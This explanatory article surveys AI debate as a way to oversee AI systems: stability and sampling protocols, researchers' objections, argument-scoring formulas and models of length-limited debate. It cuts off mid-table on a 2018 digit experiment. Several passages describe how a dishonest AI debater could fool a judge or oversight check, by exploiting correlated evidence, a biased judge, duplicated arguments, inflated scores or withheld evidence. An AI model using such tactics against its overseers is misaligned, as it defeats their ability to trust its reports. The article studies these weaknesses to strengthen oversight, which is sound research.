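This protocol works best on cumulative cases with a good margin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to a check in medical and scientific reviews, where researchers drop each study in turn and see whether the overall result changes. In their code review example, a reviewer often can't point to the bug but can see where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Alice has to supply enough tests that the whole set convinces Bob, even if he doubts each one.

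The trouble is the cost. Bob's computation in the soundness proof grows as

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where n is the length of the question in bits. For twelve observations, 2^(3q) is 2^36, or about 69 billion, before we multiply by anything else. Each extra observation multiplies it by eight. Thirty observations would take this number to about 10^27.

It grows so fast because twelve yes-or-no questions have 2^12 possible sets of answers, and Bob tracks all of them in the proof. Adjusting the distribution until Alice can't find fault with it accounts for 2^(2q), and writing it out in full accounts for another 2^q. In the first preprint, Bob stated conditional probabilities one at a time during the draw, so he never wrote out the whole distribution.

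These are upper limits on what Bob needs, and a trained system might manage with far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether anyone can prove a lower limit. They also mention an earlier construction by Cynthia Dwork and others. Theirs grows with 2^(2q) and the earlier one grows with only 2^q, but the earlier one has an extra factor that could be as large as the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks.

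Alice could also break up the case in two stages. She sorts the twelve observations into three groups of four and claims that each group has at least three sound ones. If all three claims are true, at least nine observations are sound. The factor of 2^(3q) falls to 512 for the first round and 4,096 for the second.

But grouping removes most of the argument's margin for error. All three groups have to pass, so the first round has ρ = 3. Within a group, two failures are enough to reverse the claim, so the second round has ρ = 2. The product is 6, compared with 2 when Alice presented all twelve observations at once. Two unsound observations in the same group now defeat the argument, which would have held with as many as five if the observations had not been grouped. If each observation is sound with probability 0.9, all three groups pass 85% of the time, while at least seven of the twelve observations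 are sound more than 99.9% of the time.

The margin disappears because only a yes or a no from each group reaches the next level. A group with four sound observations counts no more than a group with three, so the extra observation can't make up for a weak group. Alice can do a little better by claiming three sound observations in one group and two in each of the others, which still guarantees seven and lowers the overall sensitivity to about 4.7.

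The protocol also uses the same ρ in every round, so with three groups of three or more, ρ has to be 3 each time. Alice's guaranteed reward falls from 1/4 of the largest stake with one round to 1/27 with two. A designer has to choose between making Bob track thousands of combinations and giving Alice very little reward for honesty.

### Stability from voting

For arguments that start out unstable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a repair that goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. For each question that would go to the judge, the debaters find many separate pieces of evidence and accept the answer that most of them support. In effect, each step in a chain of argument then rests on its own small cumulative case.

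The repair works only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and no number of questions to the judge can establish that they are. If they share an error, the majority vote itself may be wrong, and the debate will then enforce a false answer even when it works as designed. This is more serious than ordinary instability, which may cause an honest Alice to lose but doesn't help a dishonest one.

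*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note, calculates that if the errors in every two pieces of evidence have a correlation of just 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. Checking the pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the correlation, because each looks as reliable as it would if the errors were independent.

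### Probabilities or random checks?

Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, designed the sampled debate partly to improve on these guarantees. Both protocols work for arguments with low ρ, but their guarantees differ.

Soundness holds only on average here, so Alice can't gain from lying overall, but on a particular question Bob's probabilities may be badly wrong and her lie may succeed. An average guarantee is good enough for training, which depends on which behaviour is rewarded in the long run. For someone who wants to know whether the factory made this town ill, it is less useful than the sampled debate's guarantee, which holds for each question.

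The two kinds of debate also differ in what each debater has to know about the other. In a sampled debate, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy first and the other responds. Once her strategy is fixed, Bob has a strategy that stops her from profiting by lying, but it is built by playing her against herself, so it may have to change if hers does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable when honesty is dominant.

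Still, stating probabilities helps with the honest mistakes that made Alice lose sampled debates, because she no longer labels anything. Suppose each of the twelve observations is sound with probability 0.9, and neither debater can tell which ones aren't. If Bob honestly gives 0.9 for each, it is almost certain that at least seven are sound, so Alice gets almost her full reward.

A dishonest Bob can take advantage of Alice's uncertainty, a case the completeness theorem doesn't cover. He can say that there is a 20% chance that six observations are unsound, which again puts each one at 90%. Alice can't gain by betting on any observation, because 90% is exactly right for each, so she gets 80% of her reward. With more rounds, Bob can turn the same 10% at the bottom into a bigger lie at the top. If ρ is 2 at every level, he can take 20% of her reward with one round, 40% with two, 80% with three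 and all of it with four.

So the sampled debate's limit of 1/ρ^d on honest mistakes applies to openly stated uncertainty too.

### Objections from other researchers

Barnes, who had identified obfuscated arguments, commented on the announcement that she was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive oversight. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on debate, asked why not. He suggested that she might already have seen obfuscation as a problem only for completeness, or might think that proving a small Bob exists was too weak a result to be useful in practice.

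Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem, since ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough to get soundness. She wanted a way to distinguish long, fragile arguments in which the debaters could quickly find any flaw, such as a mathematical proof whose concepts they understand well, from those in which they couldn't. Prover-estimator debate rejects both kinds, and she thinks it doesn't solve the examples in her original post. The hundred-step chain supports her view. Irving, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, agreed with her first comment, and the announcement leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments.

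When another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. She was using the first definition, which required errors to shrink as they passed up the argument. The revised definition allows short chains like the three steps behind the well sample, but with higher stakes. She added that stability trades off against length, and that the important thing is how quickly exploring the argument reveals the dishonest debater.

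Forum user Gurkenglas asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, as with the dirty bottle. Irving answered that in the theory, both debaters have the same methods of reasoning, as if they were two copies of one model. He said Alice shouldn't be able to hide much from Bob if Bob can also see her reasoning or context. Irving accepted that the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model.

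Charlie Steiner raised the problem of a biased judge, for example one who tends to believe cheerful claims and doubt gloomy ones. Suppose Alice can offer either "the well was clean on 95 days out of 100" or "the well was contaminated on 5 days out of 100". A consistent Bob has to give both the same probability because they mean the same thing. If the judge accepts the first and rejects the second, Alice can choose whichever one makes Bob look wrong. Irving considers this a large issue, and replied that such a bias could lead to the wrong answer even if the judge went through the entire argument without a debate. He hopes that other protocols can withstand some kinds of systematic error. His example was automated safety research, where people would love to believe that a new safety scheme works.

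Barnes also raised the more hopeful possibility that the honest debaters in her physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Pfau proposed a test of how often such evidence exists. Two debaters see a textbook proof that the judge does not see, and they argue about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can present another correct proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that debate.

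## How can the combining of the evidence itself be argued over?

When a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts, the water level stays the same. The cube pushes aside its own weight of water, and since the air weighs almost nothing, the meltwater just fills the gap that the cube leaves below the surface. Barnes and colleagues used puzzles like this one in their 2019 debates. A dishonest debater could argue that the level goes down and give three true reasons: the bubble takes up room inside the cube, the air escapes when the ice melts, and the meltwater takes up less room than the cube did.

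An honest opponent who has to dispute one of the three reasons will lose, because none of them is false and the mistake is in the step from the reasons to the answer.

Dishonest debaters in those debates often broke the problem down wrongly and then made true claims that led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such an argument than when they also made their own case. The 2019 rules therefore had both debaters present their cases at the same time, and let each object to the overall structure of the other's argument.

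### An extra question in every round

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano made this objection a permanent part of the game by adding a question to every argument about which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. An honest debater who accepts all of the opponent's subclaims can continue the debate on that question and explain why the subclaims are misleading. The question is which answer is better, rather than which is true, because it can be unclear whether a sentence counts as true, as with "The King of France is bald" when France has no king.

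In the ice cube debate, the extra question keeps the dispute narrow. The honest debater says that only the part of the cube below the surface pushes water aside. The opponent has to deny this or explain why it doesn't matter, and the judge can look up whether the claim is true.

The factory case is harder. Suppose Alice presents twelve true observations, and Bob concedes them all but says they don't show that the factory made the town ill. The next round is then about the original question, with twelve agreed facts added. Recursion was meant to spare the judge from weighing those facts together, but the judge still has to weigh them.

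The debaters can try to break the weighing down too. Alice could defend it with four subclaims:

1. Before any evidence, the odds that the factory did it were 1 to 100.
2. Each observation is twice as probable if the factory did it.
3. The observations are independent.
4. Doubling 1 to 100 twelve times gives about 41 to 1.

Bob disputes one of these, and the debate narrows again. This argument has its own extra question, but it is only whether the first three statements justify the calculation in the fourth, which a judge who knows Bayes' theorem can answer. So the judge doesn't have to weigh the evidence, as long as the debaters can write down how much each piece should count.

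Sometimes debaters can't argue over how to combine the evidence. For example, the reasons for going back to a resort hotel have no likelihood ratios. If Alice says that the clean beach outweighs the noise and Bob says it doesn't, neither may have a smaller claim to support their view. The judge then has to go through the list of reasons and decide. That is manageable with the two to four claims that the 2019 rules allowed each debater in a round, but with two hundred it is about as hard as judging without a debate.

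A dishonest Bob may want to debate how the evidence is combined. Under the 2020 rules, debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If both are willing to do so, a random draw decides who chooses, and if neither is, the debate ends. Barnes and Christiano added this penalty to stop dishonest debaters from steering back to the same question forever. But a Bob who thinks the judge is bad at weighing evidence can also accept the penalty for a chance to debate the weighing, however solid Alice's observations are.

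The extra question does help an honest Alice who has conceded that a sample bottle was dirty, because she can use it to argue that the other eleven observations are enough.

### Agreeing on the rule beforehand

In the sampled debate of Li and colleagues, everyone agrees on the aggregator, the rule for combining the subclaims, before the debate starts, so nobody argues about it. If Alice offers a breakdown that doesn't fit the aggregator, she loses at once. The aggregator must give the right answer to the main question whenever the subclaims are labelled correctly, and people must be able to verify this easily.

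This means the judge doesn't have to weigh the evidence at all. It also stops Alice from choosing whichever weighing suits her after she has seen the evidence. Bob's sampling depends on it too, because he can't calculate how sensitive a conclusion is until he knows the rule that produces it.

The rule can give some pieces of evidence more weight than others. In the formal definition, it can use the question and the wording of the subclaims as well as their labels, so it could give a blood test more weight than a rumour, or count two papers on the same data as one. But somebody has to think of these adjustments before seeing the case.

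That excludes a lot of reasonable arguments, and an honest debater with an unusual one has to recast it to fit the rule or lose. If the rule for poisoned towns has no place for a rare dye in the patients' blood, Alice can't use the dye, though it may be her best evidence. Whoever writes the rule also has to anticipate facts that change each other's weight, such as a driver reversing away after his passengers have run from the police. Li and colleagues accept that a rule may reject some correct breakdowns that are hard to verify, but think it is still useful if it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

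A bad rule is worse, because it can make a false conclusion win. In Li and colleagues' example of a majority vote among published papers, the papers might all have copied the same statistical assumption from one influential textbook, which would make a majority weak evidence. Alice could still win by labeling every paper correctly and satisfying the rule, and Bob would have no way to object. Their theorem protects the judge from false labels but assumes the rule is sound.

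Alice and Bob could partly combine the two approaches. Suppose Alice adds a thirteenth subclaim to her twelve observations, that the factory is probably to blame if at least seven of them are sound. The agreed rule now requires both this subclaim and at least seven of the observations to be true. Bob's best weights are 1 for the new subclaim and 1/6 for each observation, so ρ rises from 2 to 3 and he disputes the weighing of the evidence a third of the time. If Alice then defends the weighing with the starting odds, the likelihood ratios and independence, and all three have to be right, ρ is 3 again in the next round. Adding the subclaim lets the debaters argue about the weighing, but it raises ρ, and they still need a way to state the weighing.

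### When 2 × 2 is 2.2

When debaters weigh evidence, they are most likely to make mistakes about independence. Suppose two of Alice's observations are that the doctor near the river has been busier than usual and that the pharmacy next door has sold more stomach medicine than usual. Each has a 60% chance if the factory is poisoning the river and a 30% chance if it isn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the two ratios gives 4, but this treats the observations as independent. The doctor sends patients to the pharmacy, so the observations are partly about the same sick people.

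The table imagines 1,000 towns with a guilty factory and 1,000 with an innocent one.

| | Guilty factory | Innocent factory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and pharmacy both busy | 528 | 240 | 2.2 |
| Only the doctor busy | 72 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Only the pharmacy busy | 72 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Neither busy | 328 | 640 | 0.51 |

As Alice said, the doctor is busy in 600 guilty towns and 300 innocent ones, and the pharmacy is busy in the same number of each. But of the towns with a busy doctor, the pharmacy is also busy in 528 of the 600 guilty ones (88%) and 240 of the 300 innocent ones (80%). Once we know the doctor is busy, the pharmacy's sales have a likelihood ratio of only 88/80, or 1.1, so the combined likelihood ratio is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2.

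If Alice's twelve observations form six pairs like this, together they multiply the odds by about 113 instead of 4,096. The probability that the factory did it falls from 98% to 53%, even though every observation is sound.

Alice's multiplication assumes that in an innocent town, a busy doctor makes a busy pharmacy no more likely, and Bob can challenge that assumption like any other subclaim. He points to records from before the factory opened, which show that the pharmacy was busy in 80% of the months when the doctor was. The judge can count the months. Bob doesn't need to know what happens in guilty towns, because the pharmacy can't be busy there more than 100% of the time. Its likelihood ratio given the doctor's is therefore at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the pair's combined ratio is at most 2.5.

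Showing that none of the observations overlap is much harder. Twelve observations form 66 pairs, and some overlaps only appear among three or more observations at once. Barnes and Christiano's rule that each answer takes the earlier ones as given reduces the 66 questions to twelve. But the last question is how probable the twelfth observation would be in an innocent town where the other eleven had all turned up, and nobody has records of such a town.

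Alice can also avoid the dispute by merging observations that overlap. She presents the doctor and the pharmacy together as one sign of illness near the river, with a likelihood ratio of 2.2. This is more honest, but it shows that she has little margin. If any one of her six merged signs fails, the odds drop from 1.13:1 to about 0.52:1. All six are therefore necessary, so ρ is 6, and her cumulative case is as fragile as a chain of six steps once the overlap is counted properly.

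### Scoring every branch

Another approach drops the last-round rule, gives every argument a score, and calculates the answer from all the scores together. Researchers in computational argumentation do this with a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments with scores between 0 and 1, joined by links that each mark support or attack. A formula then calculates each argument's strength from its score and the effects of its supporters and attackers.

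A common choice is DF-QuAD (short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate"), which Antonio Rago and others proposed in 2016. It first combines the supporters of an argument into one number s and the attackers into one number a, both by the same formula:

combined strength of v₁, …, vₙ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

With no supporters, s is 0, and with no attackers, a is 0. If the argument starts with a base score b, its final strength is

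b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least a, and b − b(a − s) otherwise.

So the stronger side moves the score toward 1 or 0, by a share of the remaining distance equal to its lead.

Suppose the claim that the factory made people ill starts at 0.5. It has two supporters, the solvent in a well (0.8) and the drop in illness during the strike (0.5), and one attacker, a healthy village downstream (0.4). Bob attacks the well sample on the ground that the bottle may have been dirty (0.5). Working from the bottom up:

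- The well sample falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
- The supporters combine to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.
- The claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65.

Without Bob's objection, the claim would have ended at 0.75. If he proves that the bottle was dirty, his objection scores 1 and the claim ends at 0.55. The well sample is then worthless, but the strike still counts, whereas a last-round rule would have thrown out the whole claim.

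Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In the deeper version, it also writes one for and one against each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The model then rates each argument from 0% to 100%, and DF-QuAD uses the ratings to calculate the claim's final score. The claim counts as true if that score is above 50%.

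Anyone who disagrees with the result can change an argument's score and recalculate. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it had scored a fallacious counterargument at 0.9. A user lowered that score to 0.5, which corrected the answer. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on one side never moves the claim toward the other side.

### Five weak copies

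These calculations assume that the arguments don't overlap. Suppose a claim has one attacking argument with a score of 0.8 and one supporting argument with a score of 0.3. The claim's final score is 0.25, so the system labels it false. If the supporting argument's author instead writes it five times in different words, the copies combine to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. The claim's final score rises to 0.52, and the system labels it true.

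The system in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses a single layer with any number of supporting and attacking arguments. The model that writes these arguments is trained with rewards based on the formula, so it might learn to repeat itself, since DF-QuAD has no penalty for copies. *MArgE* (2025) combines argument trees from several language models, which may offer the same argument because they learned from the same texts. Some formulas account for similarity between arguments, and *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) cites one. But somebody still has to estimate how similar two arguments are, which raises the same dispute as the example of the doctor and the pharmacy.

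The scores aren't probabilities either, although they look like them. A real piece of evidence has the same likelihood ratio whatever the judge believed beforehand. But if the scores were probabilities, a supporter with a score of 0.6 would multiply a claim's odds by 4 when raising it from 0.5 to 0.8, and by about 151 when raising it from 0.01 to 0.604.

DF-QuAD also handles long lists of arguments badly. It combines the arguments on each side using the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, as if each argument had some chance of settling the claim alone. With enough arguments on both sides, both results get close to 1 and nearly cancel. If twelve supporters and six attackers all score 0.5, the claim moves only from 0.5 to 0.508. If the supporters instead had likelihood ratios of 2 and the attackers 1/2, the odds would be 64 to 1 in favour.

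An alternative called quadratic energy adds up the scores on each side and subtracts the attackers' total from the supporters' to get z. The claim's score then moves z²/(1 + z²) of the way toward 1 if z is positive, or toward 0 if it is negative. The twelve supporters and six attackers give z = 3 and a much more sensible final score of 0.95. But repeating an argument now helps even more, since five copies of the 0.3 argument raise the claim to 0.66 against the same 0.8 attacker.

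### Do the scores help?

Freedman and colleagues tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, about common misconceptions, questions that take several steps of reasoning, and medical exam problems. They also tested the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims. In the simplest version, each claim starts with a neutral score of 0.5, so its final score depends only on the arguments. With one argument on each side, this version was less accurate than asking the model directly in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and test. On the medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly and 74% of the time when the claim started at 0.5.

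When the model's own confidence in the claim replaced the neutral 0.5, GPT-4o's accuracy returned to 83%, and across all the tests the trees did about as well as other prompting methods. Much of the accuracy seems to come from the confidence the model assigned to the claim before it was given the arguments.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, found something similar with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about six collections of debates, such as whether a speaker's side won over more of the audience or whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case. The model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly and 65.7% with Freedman and colleagues' method. Han and colleagues' own version was right 78.4% of the time. It builds the tree from what the speakers said and takes the starting score from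 a separate model that outputs probabilities instead of text. The separate model alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the tree added 1.4 points, or about 31 questions. On questions where the separate model was at least 80% confident, adding the tree corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33.

Their most relevant test for debate kept the arguments the same and changed only how they were weighed. The formula got 78.4%. A language model that saw the same arguments, links, scores and starting probability got 75.1%, and one that saw only the text of the arguments got 73.9%. So a fixed rule can weigh arguments better than a judge with the same information. But these questions are mostly about which side won, and a method can predict well what persuades people without being good at finding the truth.

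The formula did worse on questions of fact. Han and colleagues gave each method the same ten passages from the web or a document collection. The three tests in the table involve checking claims, and the first consists of cases where sources conflict.

| Percentage correct | Language model weighs the passages | ArgRAG, an earlier formula-based method | Han and colleagues' formula-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
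| CONFACT | 78.2 | 68.7 | 69.5 |
| AVeriTeC | 78.0 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| DeepFact-Bench | 83.0 | 79.5 | 84.0 |

Their best result on the conflicting sources, 80.3%, came from a method that rates each passage's credibility, works out which passages survive the contradictions, and then has a language model weigh everything. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. Two of the five passages came from the same news report, whose headline described a burn but whose text attributed the hole to a tear from vomiting. The method treated the headline and the text as separate arguments and correctly favored the text. If the headline and text had agreed, a formula would have counted the same report twice.

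Han and colleagues also score each argument's link separately from the argument itself, and multiply the two scores. In the ice cube debate, "the air escapes" could score 1 for truth and close to 0 for its bearing on the water level, so it would hardly affect the answer. This is a graded version of the extra question from 2020. Merging the two scores into one lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 76.7%. Link scores still don't account for overlap between arguments, because each score covers only one argument.

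A more basic doubt is whether disputes fit into trees. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* says that debate "almost never corresponds to mappable arguments", and its author has seen a dozen argument-mapping projects fail. The post is about internet arguments between people. A protocol can force AI systems to write in tree form, as these experiments did, but the results on conflicting sources suggest that something can get lost when they do.

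### The price of a full tree

Recursive debate follows one path, while a scored tree with q arguments under each claim and d levels needs all q^d branches. Freedman and colleagues stop at two levels. Even with only one supporter and one attacker per claim, ten levels would produce 2,047 arguments, counting the main claim. Han and colleagues limit the growth by letting each speaker add just one supporter and one attacker per level after the first, so eight speakers produce 153 arguments at ten levels, again counting the main claim. Most arguments then go unanswered. In their tests, going from one level to two raised accuracy by only 0.09 points, or about two questions.

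A person can't check every score in a large tree, and in these systems the scores come from the models that write the arguments or from other models. Freedman and colleagues suggest that people check only the arguments with the most influence on the result. That works if a few scores are badly wrong. But suppose twelve supporting arguments each deserve 0.05 and a dishonest system gives each 0.2. Their combined strength rises from 0.46 to 0.93, which is enough to outweigh an attacking argument at 0.6 and make the system judge a false claim true. A person who checked any of the twelve would see only a weak argument with a fairly low score.

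## What goes wrong when the judge hears only part of the evidence?

Suppose a judge starts with even odds that a factory made a town ill. Alice has a hundred small signs that it did, each 1.1 times as probable if the factory is guilty. Bob has three signs that it didn't, each five times as probable if the factory is innocent. All 103 signs are true and independent. Together they put the odds that the factory is guilty at 110 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. But if each side can present only three signs, the judge hears three of Alice's weak signs and all of Bob's strong ones, and puts the probability of guilt at about 1%.

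Nobody lied, and both debaters showed their best evidence. The whole error comes from the 97 signs that Alice had no room for.

### Do opponents bring out all the facts?

A long tradition in law and politics holds that opponents will together bring out the facts. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined this idea in a model where interested parties can withhold facts but can't invent them. They found that a judge who knows what facts there might be and what the parties want may not need opponents.

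Suppose Alice is the only speaker and can show the judge any of her twelve possible observations that are sound. If all twelve are sound, she shows all twelve, so a judge who sees only eleven concludes that the twelfth is unsound. The same reasoning applies when the judge sees ten, nine or fewer, so Alice gains nothing by withholding a sound observation.

Milgrom and Roberts found that when the judge is naive or badly informed, competition between the parties is not generally enough to reveal all the evidence, though it can be if their interests are opposed enough. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition by saying that all the evidence is revealed if, whatever the facts are, some party wants them known. Alice and Bob meet this condition because Alice wants to correct the judge's probability of guilt if it is too low, and Bob wants to correct it if it is too high.

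Both arguments fail under a length limit. If Alice has room for only three observations, she shows three whether she has three or twelve, so the judge can't tell how many she has. If she has twelve, she still wants the judge to know about the other nine but can't show them.

### Five reports and room for two

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies which rules a judge should use when the debaters can't present all the evidence. In its model, five facts carry equal weight, each favours one side, and the side with the majority is right. In one example, Alice argues for television channel A and Bob for channel B. An expert has written a report for each weekday, saying which channel was better that day. Alice and Bob have read all five reports, and the judge has read none. The debaters can quote only reports in their own favour, and they can't misquote them.

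The reports could turn out in 2^5, or 32, ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein count the cases in which a rule gives the wrong verdict. The judge would never be wrong if Alice could quote three reports, but there is only time for two.

Suppose Alice is the only speaker. If any two reports are enough to convince the judge, the verdict is wrong in the ten cases where exactly two reports favour her. The judge does better by requiring either two reports from Monday to Wednesday or both Thursday's and Friday's. Whenever Alice has three or more favourable reports, two of them meet this requirement. When she has exactly two, they meet it in only four of the ten cases, so the verdict is wrong in four cases instead of ten. However, the rule rejects pairs of reports that are just as informative as the ones it accepts.

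The judge's best rule is wrong in the equivalent of five cases if both debaters quote one report at the same time, and in three cases if Alice goes first and Bob replies. A judge who only counted reports would see one for each side, have to toss a coin, and be wrong in 15 cases on average.

One of the best rules, with the facts renamed as weekdays, is:

| Alice quotes | Bob wins only if he replies with |
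|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Some of the 32 cases show how it works:

| Days that favour Alice | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, Tuesday, Thursday | She quotes Monday, and Bob can't reply with Tuesday | Alice, correctly |
| Monday, Wednesday | Bob has a winning reply to either | Bob, correctly |
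| Monday, Tuesday | She quotes Monday, and Bob can't reply with Tuesday | Alice, wrongly |
| Wednesday, Thursday | She quotes Wednesday, and Bob can't reply with Thursday | Alice, wrongly |
| Monday, Wednesday, Friday | Bob has a winning reply to all three | Bob, wrongly |

If Alice quotes Monday's report, Bob wins by replying with Tuesday's but loses by replying with Wednesday's, although the two are equally good evidence about the channels. The outcomes differ because Bob's choice also tells the judge about the reports nobody quotes. Bob knows the rule, so he would reply with Tuesday's report if it favoured him. If he replies with Wednesday's, the judge can infer that Tuesday's favours Alice. Alice then has two reports to his one, and there is a 75% chance that at least one of the remaining two favours her as well. If he replies with Thursday's, Tuesday's and Wednesday's must both favour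 Alice, so she is certainly right.

If Bob does reply with Tuesday, the chance that Alice is right is only 20%. This is partly because she chose to quote Monday, and she would have quoted a report that Bob couldn't answer if she had one.

Under this rule, Alice wins if she quotes Monday and Bob replies with Wednesday, and she also wins if she quotes Wednesday and he replies with Monday. This looks like a fallacy, but Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule treats some pair of facts this way. A rule with only three errors allows Bob at most eight winning replies, but there are ten pairs of days, so for at least one pair neither report is a winning reply to the other.

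People may already reason a little like this. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better reply to Tuesday's, about 69% chose Wednesday's. Skipping Wednesday looks like conceding that day to the other side. They say this needs more research.

They also doubt that people could use their best rule, because it can't be stated simply. In another of their examples, the debaters cite five capital cities, two of which are in the Far East. A natural rule is that Bob must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. That rule is wrong in seven cases, while a judge who didn't hear from Bob and demanded two cities from the same group would be wrong in only four. So hearing the other side can make verdicts worse if the judge interprets the reply too crudely.

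### Claims about evidence the judge doesn't hear

Glazer and Rubinstein mention a debate that never produces the wrong result and needs only one quotation. Alice names three reports that she says favour her. Bob wins if he can quote one of them against her.

This works because Alice can make a claim that goes beyond the evidence she shows. The judge believes it unless Bob disproves it, as in a recursive debate. In the earlier factory case, Alice could name seven of the twelve observations and Bob could dispute one.

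It also depends on both debaters knowing every fact for certain. Alice named only seven observations, just enough to make her case, so an honest mistake about any one of them can lose her the debate.

### A judge who takes evidence at face value

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a more general model called feature debate. The world is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is a function f that turns the world into another number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the factory is to blame. The debate goes like this:

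1. Both debaters see the whole world and, at the same time, state their answers a₁ and a₂.
2. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed N.
3. The judge, who knows in advance how probable each possible world is, works out the average value of f over the worlds that fit the revealed features. Call this f̂.
4. The first debater scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second scores the opposite.

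The debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check it. But they are rewarded for predicting the judge's final conclusion, so they give the true answer only if the debate would lead the judge to it.

If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can reveal them all and the debate finds the truth. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose a claim is true only if K features all equal 1. An honest debater has to reveal all K, while a liar only has to avoid revealing any of them.

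A liar can also use up the honest debater's turns. Suppose Bob reveals that the laboratory's licence had lapsed, and Alice has to use a turn to show that it had been renewed. The lapse and the renewal were equally unlikely beforehand, so the judge wouldn't have worried about either. If Alice needs several facts to answer a single remark by Bob, she has to use several turns.

Kovařík and Carey's results are most useful here when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Their weights then add up, in logarithms, as in the factory example. Both debaters show their N strongest pieces, and the judge ends at

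prior log-odds + (strength of Alice's best N) − (strength of Bob's best N)

The true log-odds would also include the evidence the judge didn't hear. So the judge's error is the strength of Alice's unheard evidence minus the strength of Bob's. In the opening example, Alice has 97 unheard signs, worth 13.3 doublings of the odds, and Bob has none, so the judge is off by 13.3 doublings.

If both sides leave out evidence of equal weight, the errors cancel and the judge is right even after hearing very little. A length limit therefore does the most harm when one side has a few large pieces of evidence and the other has many small ones. The side with many small pieces is at a disadvantage even when its case is much stronger.

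Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting a bad debate by checking whether changing who goes first makes a large difference to the result. If it does, the result is probably far from the truth. But this test can miss the problem in the opening example. When the evidence is independent, the order makes no difference, yet the judge is wrong by 98 percentage points.

### When a short debate is enough

Arguments can also be too short to convey even one feature in full. In a second version of the model, each turn reveals one binary digit of one feature, starting with the most significant. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error after N turns each is at most

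L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where L is the most that the answer could differ between any two worlds, and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L = 1, 25 turns each bring the judge within 1/32 of the truth, and 100 turns bring the judge within about a thousandth.

This works because, under the model's assumptions, each feature's maximum influence on the answer is half that of the feature before it. The first five features therefore account for 97% of the total possible influence, and the debaters can concentrate on those.

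The result is very different if there are a thousand features of equal weight. Suppose each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the answer is the share that are 1, and the true share is 60%. Revealing a feature takes only one digit. In 25 turns each, Alice reveals 25 ones and Bob reveals 25 zeros. The judge expects half of the other 950 to be ones, so the judge's estimate is 50%. It stays there until Bob runs out of zeros, after 400 turns each.

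Kovařík and Carey think letting debaters make broader claims is a promising improvement. Alice could then say that 600 of the thousand features are ones, and Bob would have to deny it. The debate would still need a way to settle the dispute without counting every feature, such as the random checks in sampled debate.

Unlike Glazer and Rubinstein's judge, the judge in feature debate is also naive about how the evidence was selected. It updates on Alice's 25 ones as if they had been picked at random, without considering what her choice implies about the evidence she didn't show.

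### Recognising a digit from six pixels

The first experiment with AI debate, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, was about this kind of selection and used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few of its lit pixels, picked at random. Guan and colleagues later used the same kind of classifier.

In the debate, both debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing one lit pixel each, up to four or six in total, and couldn't lie about a pixel. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge rated more likely. The debaters were search programs that needed no training. They had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

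| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can change digits | Honest wins if the liar commits to one digit |
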